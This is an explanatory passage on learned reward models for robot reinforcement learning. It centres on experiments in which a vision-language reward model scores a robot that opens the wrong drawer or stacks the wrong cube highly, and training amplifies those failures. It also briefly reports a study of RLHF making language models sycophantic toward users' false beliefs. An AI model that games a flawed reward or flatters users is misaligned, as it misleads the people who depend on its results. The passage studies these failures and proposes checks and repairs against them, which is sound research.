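The measure is also a poor guide to individual steps. Suppose a model orders 100 frames correctly except that it swaps the two frames in each successive pair, giving 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on. The correlation is 0.9994, yet 50 of the 99 steps have a negative difference reward.

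TOPReward itself needs no training on robot data. It prompts an existing vision-language model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. In its own tests, these scores correlated positively with frame order. When Chen and colleagues used a version of it to classify their robots' attempts, it scored −0.22 for folding shorts and −0.44 for the whiteboard task, on a scale from −1 to 1.

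Low error on demonstrations also doesn't guarantee that a model will classify attempts well. In the same tests, ReWiND, a small model, had a lower error on demonstrations than a fine-tuned Robometer (0.036 against 0.043) but was much worse at classifying attempts to fold shorts (0.17 against 0.67).

*Position* (2026) describes reward models giving high scores to a robot that seems to make steady progress while nuts spill outside the plate. In tool-use tasks, the models' ranking of two attempts matched people's only 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

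Nie and colleagues found that a model can get more comparisons right and still provide a worse reward. After further training on comparisons alone, their model ordered 59% of the test comparisons correctly, but its scores varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, so the shaping reward was almost zero. Adding time labels lowered accuracy to 54% but increased the variation to 0.51.

This combined model was far from accurate, but it was the most useful for training. Policies trained with it averaged 37% success over the course of training on four tasks, compared with 20% for time labels alone. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* cautions that success rates also depend on exploration, the policy's design and how the robot is reset, so a better policy doesn't prove that the reward measures progress accurately. Even an accurate model may be too noisy for control or too slow to run at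 every step.

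## When success and a specific failure rise together: the CriticHack experiments, 2026

A rising success rate doesn't prove that a learned reward is sound. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images. The robot learned to open the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the upper one by mistake more often.

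The usual reward failures are easier to notice. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that never completed a nut-assembly task, even though its predicted reward rose during training. *SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes such cases, where predicted success is high and true success is low, from cases where the reward is too flat or noisy to learn from. Measuring true success reveals both problems, but it would not reveal the drawer robot's failure.

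### Robometer and RoboReward

Most of the CriticHack experiments use Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The model takes an instruction and eight frames of a video. For each frame, it predicts the fraction of the task that is complete and the probability that the task is finished. Given a second video, it also predicts which of the two follows the instruction better.

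The progress targets rise evenly over a successful demonstration, and the success target is 1 only at the last frame. Failed attempts have no obvious progress label, so the model learns from them by comparison. Some comparisons pair a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Others include a video made for a different instruction, whose progress target is 0 throughout, or a partly reversed video, whose falling targets are there so that the model learns about lost progress. Training minimises the sum of the losses for progress, success and comparisons.

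Adding comparisons to the progress labels made the scores considerably more useful. On recordings from new scenes, Liang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the final scores and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. It was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the data also included failed attempts.

In the main test on a real robot arm, the reward is −1 per step plus the predicted progress. When the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6, the robot gets 0 instead of −1 for that step and the episode ends. As in Fang and colleagues' tests on a real arm, the robot loses reward by waiting near the goal. But a false detection of success also ends the losses, much as crashing did in the corridor example.

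With this recipe, the arm's success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table rose from 20% to 85% in about 40 minutes. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on the pot, it rose from 20% to 70%. With RoboReward, the strongest competing reward model, the rates were 55% on the first task and 20% on the second. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained that model to score a whole episode from 1 to 5. Most of their recordings showed successes, so they created examples of failure by pairing videos with the wrong instructions and by cutting videos short. On three simulated tasks, versions of a reward model with lower error on held-out episodes tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that accuracy on recorded episodes is a good guide to how well a reward will work in training.

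RoboReward often gives high scores to a robot that handles the wrong object. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot should put an onion in a pot but puts an egg there instead, and the two sizes of RoboReward scored this 4 and 5 out of 5. In the bowl experiment, Liang and colleagues counted 45 false detections of success with RoboReward and none with Robometer, so Robometer seemed to have solved the problem.

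### Opening the wrong drawer

In the drawer task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm doesn't open the middle drawer far enough but opens the upper one more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. The experimenters read these outcomes from the simulator, while the reward model receives only images.

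The robot uses a diffusion policy, which generates actions by refining random noise in several steps. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. It then trained with PPO for 5,040 episodes with the reward model frozen.

Luo and colleagues tested two rewards based on Robometer: the predicted probability of success at the last frame, and the episode's total reward under Liang and colleagues' recipe. The robot received either reward only once, at the end of the episode, so the experiments test which outcomes the rewards favour, not how well step-by-step feedback guides learning. For comparison, a third reward was the middle drawer's true opening divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

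| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, final success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, progress recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three learned rewards increased wrong-drawer openings by about 11 points. With true completion as the reward, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. The optimiser, the initial policy and the drawers were the same in every row, so the difference comes from the reward. Every run with a learned reward showed the increase, as did three further runs with Robometer's success probability.

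The recipe's success detector helps explain why the recipe did no better. In a related set of 4,464 episodes, the detector fired in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. It also fired earlier in those failures, at step 236 on average, compared with step 295 in successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore tended to end the step costs sooner than opening the right one.

In a separate study with another drawer layout, most new wrong-drawer failures came from attempts that had previously opened neither drawer far enough. Luo and colleagues compared the same test episodes before and after training with Robometer's success probability as the reward. Of those earlier attempts, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. The policy had already trained on both reward models,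 so this study is a less clean test of the reward.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulator-trained policies on a Franka arm with a matching cabinet for 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer, final success probability | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

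The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer openings, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. Their success rates are too close to tell apart with this many trials. Someone who recorded only successes could easily have judged the two rewards equally good.

### Reweighting by the exponential of the reward

To explain the result, Luo and colleagues consider training that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the initial policy:

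E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the initial policy and π the trained one. The KL divergence measures how much the attempts they produce differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution changes the probability of each possible attempt τ according to the exponential of its reward:

π(τ) is proportional to π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β).

An invented example with β = 0.5 shows the consequence. Suppose that every attempt with the same outcome receives the same score.

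| Outcome | Initial share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × exponential | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other failure | 70% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.04 | 40% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.69 | 27% |
| Success | 16% | 0.85 | 5.47 | 0.88 | 34% |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 2.61, gives the new shares. The shares of success and wrong-object failures both roughly double, even though success scores higher. Those gains come from the other failures, which score far below both.

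When a strong penalty lets the policy change only a little, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts. This overall average is 0.39 in the example, and the wrong-object failures score 0.80. If they scored 0.30 instead, the overall average would be 0.32, and their share would fall from 14% to about 12%. In the real drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 overall.

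Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the same condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means stronger optimisation.) They also show that the change in a behaviour's frequency is proportional to both p(1 − p), where p is its initial frequency, and a gap in exponentiated rewards. The frequency of a behaviour that the initial policy almost never shows therefore changes little unless its reward is extremely high.

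Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. With β = 0.01, more than 99% of the attempts in the invented example would be successes, because every success scores slightly higher than the wrong-object failures. But real scores vary within each outcome, and in the study with the other drawer layout, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts opened the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise. In one run, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4. The same mechanism can also produce the familiar reward failure, in which true success declines.

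The formula only approximates the main experiments, because training a whole network can create new behaviour as well as change how often old behaviour occurs. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial attempts until their average reward had risen by as much as it did in training. For Robometer, this predicted an increase of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer openings. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For another reward, the formula predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16. The formula appears to predict the direction of a change better than its size.

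### How good overall accuracy hid the fault

A common measure of a reward model is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer achieved 0.850. When the comparison included only successes and wrong-drawer failures, it achieved 0.539, barely better than guessing.

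The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not. Robometer separated successes from those 352 with an AUROC of 0.914, so the total is

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the total would still have been 0.76. The average error that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues recommend can hide a rare type of failure in the same way. Their correlation between accuracy and policy performance may hold in general even if it can't be used to predict which mistakes a policy will learn.

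To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction and scored the same recordings again. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to about 0.01, so the model does respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer without completing the original task averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

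Robometer's training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, but the procedure does not ensure that these videos show the instructed action on a neighbouring object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples. A penalty for uncertainty in states outside the training data, like the one used with goal proximity, might not help, because an opening drawer is familiar from training and the model can be confidently wrong about which drawer it is.

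*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) independently tested Robometer on about 10,000 attempts from each of the four LIBERO task groups and found similar unevenness. Robometer judged success almost perfectly on the Object tasks but less accurately on the Spatial and long tasks. The Spatial tasks specify an object by its location, as the drawer instruction does, but the test doesn't establish why Robometer did worse on them.

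### Predicting the failure before training

The reweighting argument needs only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions before training. They tested the argument on a task in which an arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, is either blue or almost the same red.

The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. A wrong stack competes directly with a correct one in this task, so what matters is whether it scores higher than a correct stack, not higher than the average of all attempts.

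Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position. When the near-red decoy was in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, so the experimenters predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. Training on true success from the same starting point eliminated them.

With the two cubes swapped, the preference for the second position favoured the correct cube. The experimenters predicted no increase in wrong stacks, which fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88%. In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer distinguished the blue cube well, and the policy had to use the same position preference for both decoys. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 84%.

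The resulting check takes four steps:

1. Run the initial policy on the test episodes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, though they made two of the predictions after training. It also gives a warning on the videos from the physical robot, where Robometer's average score on the initial policy's trials was 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

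Someone has to decide which attempts compete, and a wrong choice can reverse the prediction. In the swapped stacking arrangement, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts and 0.73 for successful stacks. Comparing wrong stacks with all attempts would have predicted an increase, but they disappeared, because the correct comparison was with successful stacks.

The check also covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already makes. If the robot discovers a new way of earning a high score during training, the initial attempts may not include it. Outside a simulator, a person has to watch and label the videos, but only for one set of attempts.

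### Putting the other objects back

Optimising less does not solve the problem. In the study with the other drawer layout, success and wrong-drawer openings rose together throughout training. Wrong-drawer openings were up 0.7 points after a quarter of the training and 3.8 points at the end. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the problem worse, because the difference ranked most wrong-drawer failures above successes.

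In the same study, multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a classifier trained on simulator outcomes raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings. But the classifier alone did just as well, so Robometer contributed nothing measurable. Training the classifier required 384 labelled attempts.

The other repair needs no labels. After an attempt ends, the program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, and redraws the images. The same Robometer then scores them. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start, so the attempt no longer looks like progress. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-drawer failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes.

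Training with the re-rendered reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9, almost the same as training with true completion as the reward. On the physical robot, the resulting policies succeeded about as often as those trained with the original Robometer reward, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%.

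Two control experiments show that returning the objects was essential. When the program redrew the images without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. When the program gave no reward to any attempt that moved an unmentioned object by more than 1 mm, successes on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot usually nudged another drawer even when it succeeded, so this rule withheld the reward from 85 of the original 88 successes.

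The repair requires a list of the objects that the instruction mentions and a simulator that can restore past states. It therefore can't score training attempts made on a real robot, although a policy trained this way can run on one. The repair also removes evidence of side effects, so a robot that opened both drawers could receive as much reward as one that opened only the middle drawer. This did not cause a noticeable problem here, since the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by about 5 points under both the re-rendered reward and true completion. It could matter in tasks where disturbing other objects does damage, or where the robot has to move an unmentioned obstacle to reach its target.

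The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, and only the drawer task was also tested on a physical robot. The initial policies failed most of the time, so there were many low-scoring attempts that training could replace with other outcomes. A policy that already succeeds in most attempts has a higher average score, so a wrong-object failure would need a higher score to become more common.
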